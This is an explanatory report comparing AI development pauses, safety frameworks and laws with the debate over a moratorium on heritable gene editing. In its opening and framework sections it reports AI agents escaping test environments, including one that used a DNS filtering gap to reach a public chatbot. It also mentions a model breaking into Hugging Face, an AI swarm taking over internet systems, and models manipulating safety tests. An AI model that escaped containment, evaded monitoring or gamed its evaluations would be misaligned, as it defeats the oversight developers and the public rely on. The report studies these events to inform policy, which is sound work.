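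The second pause began with a training task in which an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the agent first tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff saw it three minutes later.

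OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that this gap was closed and had tested the system further. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause had ended on 1 October and that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

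OpenAI's pause had an exit condition but no set length, like the US funding pause on gain-of-function research. The funding pause lasted 38 months, and OpenAI's lasted 11 days. One reason is surely that OpenAI had a specific fault to fix, while the government had to write a policy. Another may be that OpenAI set the condition itself, judged whether it had been met, and lost money until it was.

Anthropic delayed only a model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Amodei said there had been no security incident and no credible concern of one, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend, and would wait longer if necessary. Parekh (2026), in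 *AI*, dates the delay from November to January.

Amodei called the 14-day waiting period an experiment and a "first small step". It could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after Claude models escaped from test environments. It gave no dates for that pause.

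### How much time would these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delays with a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures for the waits and for Anthropic's training delay, and Larsen and Dean give a figure for the cap.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to AI that fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
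| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two points |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on capabilities computing | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" |

The figures for the first three measures are medians. Lifland warns that the range around the 60 to 90 day estimates is wide, and Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. The year for the cap isn't strictly comparable with the months for the waits, because it refers to a different event. Nobody can yet check the model against a real slowdown, and its builders want a much longer slowdown. Still, they had little reason to make a 14-day wait look useful, and Lifland called its effect "non-negligible".

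Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay is the most surprising. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The estimate is so small because the company's other research continues during the delay, so the training run benefits from six more weeks of ideas and experiments when it starts. Lifland thought the model slightly understated the setback, but even five times the estimate would be about two weeks. The delay may still have been worthwhile for its stated purpose, since better protection for the weights doesn't depend on how far the delay sets back the frontier.

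The estimates for the waiting periods are probably too high for the rules as Amodei wrote them. Lifland called it generous to assume that the longer wait would cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could keep using a series of slightly better models.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, did a simpler calculation. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would pass before humans lost control, and that no progress would happen during each 14-day wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this as an optimistic assumption, and during a real wait researchers would keep working with the previous model. Lifland's figure of four weeks also suggests that the assumption was optimistic, although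 the two figures measure the delay to different events.

### Should developers stop altogether?

Amodei, Leicht and Häggström all worry that AI could improve faster than people can control it. Amodei thinks progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI now helps to build AI. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm than the one in July could take over much of the internet. Leicht adds that institutions already struggle to keep up. A law is hard to write if passing it takes longer than a model generation, and a regulator who reads quarterly reports may miss a lot between them.

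Amodei and Häggström disagree about whether AI development should stop. Amodei's first objection is the loss of benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay means many more deaths. Leaving existing models in use would preserve some of these benefits, and under a cap customers would get more computing power than before. But cures that depend on stronger models would still come later. Häggström answers that a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid that. His argument is persuasive if the danger is as great as he thinks, but much less so if careful development can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes.

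Amodei also asks what developers would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the risks of that year's weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. This is a good argument against the 2023 letter but a weaker one against a halt now, because researchers could keep studying existing models and, by his own account, would still have plenty to learn from them.

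Leicht's main objection is that a halt could end badly, with progress resuming from a worse position. For example, if chips and ideas pile up during a halt, which AI researchers call an overhang, the first training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in capability when people have had no recent practice with stronger models. Lifland and colleagues' proposals partly answer this, since they would follow the halt with limits on computing or on the models that do research. The objection is much stronger against a halt that simply expires, as the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter might have done.

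Leicht also makes a political argument for pacing that should appeal to people who dislike regulation. If AI alarms politicians before a workable way to slow it is ready, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories. Slower progress now might prevent that.

Governments are most swayed by the objection that rivals would catch up. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which matters more than a lead of a few months in research. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers, so the country with more chips can speed up again when it needs to. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its chips while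 US companies compete, and US export controls failing. The argument is stronger for pacing than for a long halt, because during a halt the extra American chips would do no research while China's did.

Lifland and colleagues reply differently, arguing that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and might steal American methods. The US would then lose less of its lead during a pause, but it would still lose some, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

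Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, US companies would, under his plan, resume as slowly as they could without losing. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if nobody else does. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's latest offer to slowing down to 85.

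Much of this disagreement is about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and that no national measure can therefore be enough. But the waiting periods look too short even on Amodei's estimate. By Lifland's figures, a 60 to 90 day wait would gain less than half a year, and only the 15% cap, of the measures modelled, would gain about the year that Amodei hopes for.

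## What do standing AI frameworks require, and can they stop a developer?

A standing framework is meant to hold back only dangerous models, and only until the developer has adequate safeguards, whereas a waiting period or a compute cap holds back every new model. Anthropic published the first standing framework for frontier AI in September 2023. By early 2026 another 11 companies had followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also made laws that use parts of this approach. Companies have sometimes stopped their own work for reasons set out in these frameworks, but very few people outside a company have the power to make it stop.

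### From a threshold to a decision

Company frameworks differ in detail, but most have roughly the same six steps. OpenAI's experience in 2026 with Astra, a model that turned out to be very good at hacking, is an example.

1. The developer sets a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, has two, called High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.
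2. The developer tests the model. In August OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical. After more tests it announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first model at that level.
3. The result determines which safeguards the developer needs. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.
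4. The developer argues, from test results and attempts to break the safeguards, that they are good enough.
5. Someone decides. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.
6. If the safeguards fall short, the developer delays the release or stops training. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported.

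The last step is common on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

OpenAI set Astra's threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. It still gave the model its highest rating, which meant extra work and delay, so the process was more than a formality. But that rating may have been hard to avoid after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If the company had chosen a lower rating, outsiders would have had trouble proving it wrong.

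### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for seeing how such a promise holds up, because the company has published every version. The first version set protections for each of a series of AI Safety Levels, which were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outpaced the company's safety procedures.

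| Version | Date | When Anthropic would stop | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If it lacked the safeguards for the next level | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The same | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Only if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals have strong safeguards | Everything else |
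| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | The same, but it might also pause in other cases | The extra pauses are optional |

The promise therefore depended on what rivals did well before 2026. Williams and Freund found the broader 2024 exception in a footnote, and many readers never noticed it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast.

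The conditions also changed as models came closer to them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it put level 3 into effect for the first time. Anthropic reasonably explained that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards and that few employees could steal a model, but it was still changing a requirement that it would soon have to meet.

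In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is still current, Anthropic defends the 2026 change by arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

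Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They accepted it after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk. They had never thought a pause was likely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also preferred that Anthropic retreat openly rather than silently, but thought it was replacing hard barriers with arguments that it judges reasonable itself.

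Honesty is a good reason to drop a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but it doesn't explain why the company replaced it with so little. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or a board vote before the release of any model above a set level. Anthropic could make both without losing the AI race.

### When would Anthropic have to stop now?

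The commitments to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic's example is a year in which training runs use three times as much computing power and better methods make that power three times as effective, a ninefold gain. At double the speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

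Suppose Anthropic is about to finish such a model. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them before it continues. But if one rival is just as advanced and lacks strong safeguards, neither commitment applies. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this could easily happen.

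Anthropic admitted that the threshold itself "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, kept overall progress steady.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it justifies going ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must also approve. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for a review at any time. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their criticisms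 but have no power to stop the company.

Version 3.4 did not require Anthropic to delay its next model in November. A company can evidently be more cautious than its framework requires, but nobody could have held Anthropic to the delay.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI has moved in the other direction since the summer, adding conditions to work it does before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody predicted and the arguments are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

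OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes them in detail. In the first stage, research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. In the second, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of its staff's coding work. The last stage, public release, requires further tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models.

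If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model. In September the company took two and a half hours to stop the run in which an agent had got onto the internet. A central control system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers did not build a stop function into their own programs.

The review before internal use is the most valuable of these changes, since a model used inside an AI company can do harm even if no customer ever sees it. OpenAI still makes the decision itself. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. That should make a bad decision easier to detect, but OpenAI has not announced any power for the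 assessors to veto one.

### What can the law stop?

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with rules abroad and found that many of them require developers to write and publish a safety framework and assess their models' risks. Laws of this kind require a developer to go through most of the six steps, but not to get anyone's permission at the end.

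California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. No official can block training, internal use or release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own published framework. This gives legal force to voluntary promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

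New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The Act has no licensing step either. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but the company may release and retire several models between audits.

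The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the trillion-weight model described earlier would use about 12 times that many. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. But these powers apply to models on the European market. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance and cannot order a company to stop training one.

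The Act's code of practice goes further in its wording. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains, although the Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

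### The White House accord and federal power

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on voluntary audits. Amodei wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. A company that declines an audit breaks no law, and an unfavourable audit does not by itself stop a model.

The federal government can nevertheless stop one, as it showed in June when it cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on criteria it has not specified. ARI has reason to stress the disorder because it wants Congress to pass a federal framework. The June order is the only clear example here, but it makes the claim plausible. Unlike the state laws, which set out conditions but can't block a release,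 the federal government has blocked access without first setting out its conditions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now want Congress to set requirements for AI developers. Amodei argued in a June essay that transparency laws were not enough. In November he added that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points despite finding Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". OpenAI asked for mandatory national requirements in its *AI policy window*. It has since proposed a series of thresholds, at each of which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would be how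 well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not proposed a threshold for this check or a way to pass it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create an emergency power and a standard for auditors. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, both would apply only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of a single event that kills or badly injures at least 50 people or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property.

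### Westover's case against pacing by safety case

In late November the AI Futures Project, which had proposed caps and waiting periods in the summer, published an argument against the alternative. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which, before deploying a model, a company must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

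Westover first supposes that a magic box can tell whether deploying a model would do direct harm, but argues that relying on the rule alone would still be a mistake. Even if a company follows it, thieves could steal its research methods and build the dangerous model themselves. The rule also takes effect late, which Westover compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Rivals and foreign governments are also more likely to believe a company that makes a sacrifice by slowing down now than one that promises to stop later. And if bad test results can halt a company, it has a reason to run fewer risky tests and keep its models to itself, so the public learns less about what they can do.

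Westover's other main argument is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, and their approval would lend those models credibility. Vague standards would also leave room for favouritism between companies.

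As a stopgap, he would prefer limits that need little judgement. One option is to ban the use of models less than six months old for AI research. Another is to cut the computing power used for such research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to nothing. While these limits were in place, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment.

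### How good are the replies?

The complaint about scope applies to the rule Westover describes but not to every safety case. OpenAI wants documents before training continues, and Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that only its staff use. A safety case can cover theft too. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry be able to show that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not do much harm by stealing a model's weights. Stolen research methods are harder to deal with, because a company could lose them before it has a dangerous model to make a safety case for.

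A framework could also restrain a developer earlier by requiring a safety margin. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because testing was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be. Westover's point about the brakes therefore still holds, at least until testing improves.

His claim that nobody can make the argument does not hold while a model is too weak to do serious damage, because the developer can show that it is too weak. Anthropic expects its early cases on sabotage to rely heavily on this. Such arguments stop working when the model gets stronger, as Astra did in cybersecurity. The developer then has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, and Westover doubts those arguments.

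If nobody can make the argument, though, a strict auditor would refuse every dangerous model, and the framework would amount to a ban. Westover is in effect predicting that auditors won't be strict. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, another forum post, proposes as a remedy a binding standard that competition cannot weaken, with release depending on an independent body's finding. The proposal makes sense, but the standard still has to include criteria an auditor can check.

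The best reply is that fixed limits ignore actual risk. A six-month wait holds back a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and when it ends, the developer can deploy the dangerous model whether or not anyone has made it safe. Schaefer made much the same complaint about a five-year moratorium on heritable editing. Westover partly agrees. Ideally, he would have a competent organisation continually weigh which research is worth doing, but he thinks nobody could agree on one or write it into law. He also worries that safety cases might stop American companies for too long and let an adversary get ahead, but a fixed limit could do that too.

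For the next year or so, Westover seems to have the better argument, because a model's age is easier to check than an argument about its motives. But his limits only delay models and don't show when one is ready, so something like a safety case needs to replace them. Anthropic seems to be moving towards a combination of the two approaches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research separately from the safety of particular models, and Amodei's proposed law covers both.

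### How the conditions compare with those for heritable editing

The 2020 commission's laboratory thresholds are much easier to measure than anything in an AI framework. Researchers can count new mutations in edited embryos and compare the count with that in unedited ones. AI frameworks have some numbers, such as Anthropic's factor of five, but those determine when the conditions begin to apply. To meet the conditions, a developer needs a "strong argument", and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether it has one.

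AI also lacks a natural baseline like the unedited embryo. The nearest equivalent is rivals' models, which Anthropic uses as a comparison when it assesses how much risk its own models add. If every company becomes more reckless, that baseline shifts, and each can truthfully report that it adds little risk. Unlike an embryo, a model may also change its behaviour when it is examined. Anthropic warns that models may detect and manipulate tests, and that AI may soon do much of the analysis on which the risk assessments depend.

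Under the 2020 pathway, a national regulator would judge the clinic's application, whereas AI companies mostly judge themselves, as He Jiankui could after the 2015 summit. But the companies do publish their reasoning, and some now let outsiders check that reasoning.

The frameworks differ most in what happens when someone fails to meet their conditions. A clinic without approval under the 2020 pathway could not go ahead, and in China implanting an edited embryo can mean prison. An AI developer whose safety case fails can usually choose to carry on, and the state fines are small enough to treat as a business expense. Only the European Commission has both published rules and a legal power to take a model off the market. However, AI companies apply their conditions to real models every few months, under commercial pressure. No regulator has yet had to apply the 2020 thresholds to a couple who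 want a child, so nobody knows how firmly a regulator would hold to them.

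## What message does each tool send?

Neither a moratorium nor a conditional framework can force everyone to comply, so both depend partly on what other people conclude from them. A statement informs people only if they understand it and have some reason to believe it. Clear wording may be enough if they already trust the speaker or can check what happens. Otherwise, the statement has to involve a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would not make, which economists call a costly signal.

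Suppose a company gains $10 million in goodwill if people believe it takes safety seriously. Delaying a product costs any company $15 million in lost sales, but a company that really fears an accident values the extra safety work at $8 million, so its net cost is $7 million. Only a company that fears an accident gains by delaying, so observers can infer from a delay that the company is sincere. If a delay cost only $5 million in lost sales, insincere companies would delay too, and observers couldn't tell them from sincere ones.

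A moratorium usually sends the clearer message, and researchers who join it give something up at once. Under a conditional framework, nobody gives anything up until a project fails the conditions, so outsiders have to trust that someone will enforce them.

### How He Jiankui used the 2017 report

He Jiankui told the hospital's reviewers in his March 2017 ethics application that the US academies had just approved, "for the first time", the idea of editing embryos to treat serious disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* The academies don't approve experiments, and their committee had written that heritable editing "is not ready to be tried in humans". But he was right that the committee had not called for a moratorium and thought trials might one day be acceptable.

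He made a similar claim in Hong Kong on 26 November 2018, when Alta Charo, who had helped write the 2017 report, asked him at dinner whether he understood its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered, according to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019). The criteria included a gene "convincingly demonstrated" to cause the disease, credible animal studies and reliable oversight. He had done experiments on mouse and monkey embryos, but CCR5 doesn't cause a disease, and provincial investigators said he had forged the ethics papers. Begley (2019), in *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos*, wrote that it was unclear whether he believed his claim or wanted others to share the blame.

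The dates suggest that he used the report more as cover than as a guide. Investigators traced the project back to June 2016, eight months before the report came out. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California that making gene-edited people before the safety problems were solved would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, with those problems still unsolved, he applied for ethics approval. The US academies had published their report in the meantime, so he could cite it.

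A call for a moratorium would have given He Jiankui nothing to cite. The committee had admitted that its criteria were "necessarily vague" because different societies would view them differently, and it could not stop an applicant from deciding for himself whether he met them.

### Would a moratorium have stopped him?

People who blame He Jiankui's experiment on the weakness of earlier statements have to show that he cared what leading scientists thought and misjudged it. They also have to show that a clearer "no" would have changed his plans, or those of someone he depended on.

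Some evidence suggests that he misjudged his colleagues. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, noted his claim that the words and actions of prominent US and British scientists had influenced him. Matthew Porteus, the Stanford physician who tried to talk him out of the experiment, thought the strength of the criticism probably surprised him. He also had reason to expect praise at home. Chen and colleagues recount that the website of the *People's Daily* first celebrated the births as "a historical breakthrough" and deleted the article after the outcry.

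Their opponents have to show that he knew scientists were against him and would have gone ahead whatever they wrote. His remark in January 2017 shows that he knew the official position. That July, after his trial had begun, he warned a CRISPR conference that a single failure "may kill the entire field". Porteus had helped write the 2017 report, so when he objected in January 2018, it was about as clear a "no" as a member of that committee could give. By April a woman in the trial was pregnant. Sarah Norcross, who runs the charity that publishes BioNews, argued that a moratorium would not have deterred someone who acted secretly and against a clear consensus. Charo made the same point about her own committee's choice of words.

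In an interview with Kearney in *A Viable Path Toward Responsible Use*, Jennifer Doudna said that she and her colleagues had "effectively called for a moratorium" in 2015 while avoiding the term, and that He Jiankui had ignored it. She concluded that moratoria were no longer strong enough. A supporter of moratoria could reply that the problem was the group's reluctance to use the word.

The opponents seem to be right about He Jiankui himself, but a clearer rule might have affected the people around him. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, says he had discouraged the experiment, but he answered news of the pregnancy with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who never agreed with the plan, told Cloer in *Genetically Modified Babies* that he had advised going "very, very slowly". Someone who wanted to go ahead could take that as advice about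 timing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Another profile of the CRISPR-babies guy* describes He Jiankui as hearing only what he wanted to hear.

*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan defended their silence partly by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. Chen and colleagues argue that speaking out earlier could have prevented the births, since the experiment closed as soon as it became public. In 2019, Lander and colleagues asked scientists to pledge to report unsanctioned attempts. If such a pledge had existed in 2017, one of the roughly 60 people who knew or suspected might have spoken up. But there is no direct evidence that anyone would have, and they already knew about the 2015 statement.

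Jin-Soo Kim, who helped organise the 2018 summit, thought that an open investigation and punishment would deter people better than a moratorium, according to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019). Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan supported a moratorium but wanted substantial penalties to show that governments were serious.

### One statement, several audiences

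Scientists planning research learn more from a list of conditions than from a plain "no", because the list shows what evidence is missing. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, argued at the 2018 summit that a rigorous pathway could also help prevent irresponsible experiments, according to the National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019). But a list is easy to quote selectively. The summit's organisers wrote in a single paragraph that the risks were too great for clinical trials and that it was time to define a pathway towards them.

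Much of the public heard mainly that scientists had declined to stop. One news report was headlined *Science Summit Denounces Gene-Edited Babies Claim, But Rejects Moratorium*. More than 100 activists, bioethicists, scientists and others had asked the summit's organisers to call for moratoria, to show that "science is not out of control". When an editorial two weeks later called for international agreement on standards, Marcy Darnovsky told NPR it was an effort to turn a reckless experiment into "a green light". Ben Hurlbut asked why, because one person had crossed a line, it was urgent to agree on how to cross it next time.

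Legislators can write a simple ban into law fairly easily, and many already had. Speakers from seven jurisdictions at the summit, including China, all described prohibitions. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, therefore saw little need for another statement. Margaret Hamburg had doubts about enforcement but told Scientific American that a moratorium "conveys a strong message".

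O'Neill also worried that a formal moratorium could reduce funding for important research. The proposal exempted laboratory work, but a cautious funder could overlook that, as Kaan and colleagues did. They worried that stigma would discourage researchers in neighbouring fields. Wei Wensheng, a CRISPR researcher at Peking University, signed the proposal out of nearly the opposite concern, that the controversy over edited babies would overshadow gene therapy for patients. A clear line between the two could protect gene therapy. Governments never adopted the 2019 moratorium, so nobody can tell from experience which effect is larger.

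The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) endorsed the proposed moratorium, while an official at Britain's Wellcome Trust, another large research funder, doubted that it was the best way forward. The NIH endorsement was a weak signal because the agency was already barred from funding research that edits embryos and had nothing to give up.

### What people made of the five years

A stated end date ought to make a moratorium more credible. A government is more likely to keep a five-year promise than a permanent one, and researchers can see that the moratorium isn't a permanent ban in disguise.

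People misread how long the moratorium would last. Doudna thought it was indefinite. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that she told STAT she preferred "strict regulation that precludes use" until the open questions were settled. In the short run, such regulation would have had much the same effect as a moratorium. Stuart Newman of New York Medical College, who opposed heritable editing altogether, called the proposal a three-year moratorium in comments collected in the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*.

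*Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a 2024 commentary by a medical ethicist, contains the oddest misreading. It says that a five-year international moratorium followed He Jiankui's experiment, but no such moratorium existed. The commentary was a reply to three researchers who, by its account, had proposed criteria for future trials because the moratorium was about to expire. The date was evidently more memorable than the conditions that were supposed to follow it. Schaefer had warned of a similar mistake in 2019, that people might think permanent bans would lapse after five years.

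Some opponents of heritable editing took the moratorium's end date as a sign that approval would follow. Newman expected the proposed international framework to end in "a consensus to proceed with caution". Hille Haker, an ethicist at Loyola University, objected that a moratorium shouldn't state its outcome in advance and thought this one did. Lander and colleagues had written that no outcome should be ruled out, but Lander also said they wanted to "force the spotlight on what comes next". If a moratorium has an end date but no stated decision to be made then, people are free to guess what the decision will be.

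### What AI companies show by slowing down

The AI statements and pauses also differ in how clear they were and what they cost.

| Step | Clarity | Cost to those who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | High: at least six months, nothing stronger than GPT-4 | Little for most signatories; developers would have borne it |
| July 2026 employee statement | Low on when to slow down and by how much | Little for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, which endorsed it |
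| OpenAI's September pause | High: it had a stated fault to fix | 11 days of its most advanced training |
| Anthropic's training delay | Fairly high, though the company may extend it | At least six weeks for its next model |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | High, but the company calls it an experiment | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capabilities research |

The 2023 letter was clear, but the companies that would have had to stop did not agree to it, and training continued. The July 2026 statement came from people with much more at stake. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google's head of AI safety was among the 1,134 people who signed on the first day. When people whose careers depend on AI progress say it may need slowing, that is better evidence of real concern than the same words from a critic. Signing doesn't show that they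 would accept a slowdown, because the statement didn't ask for one.

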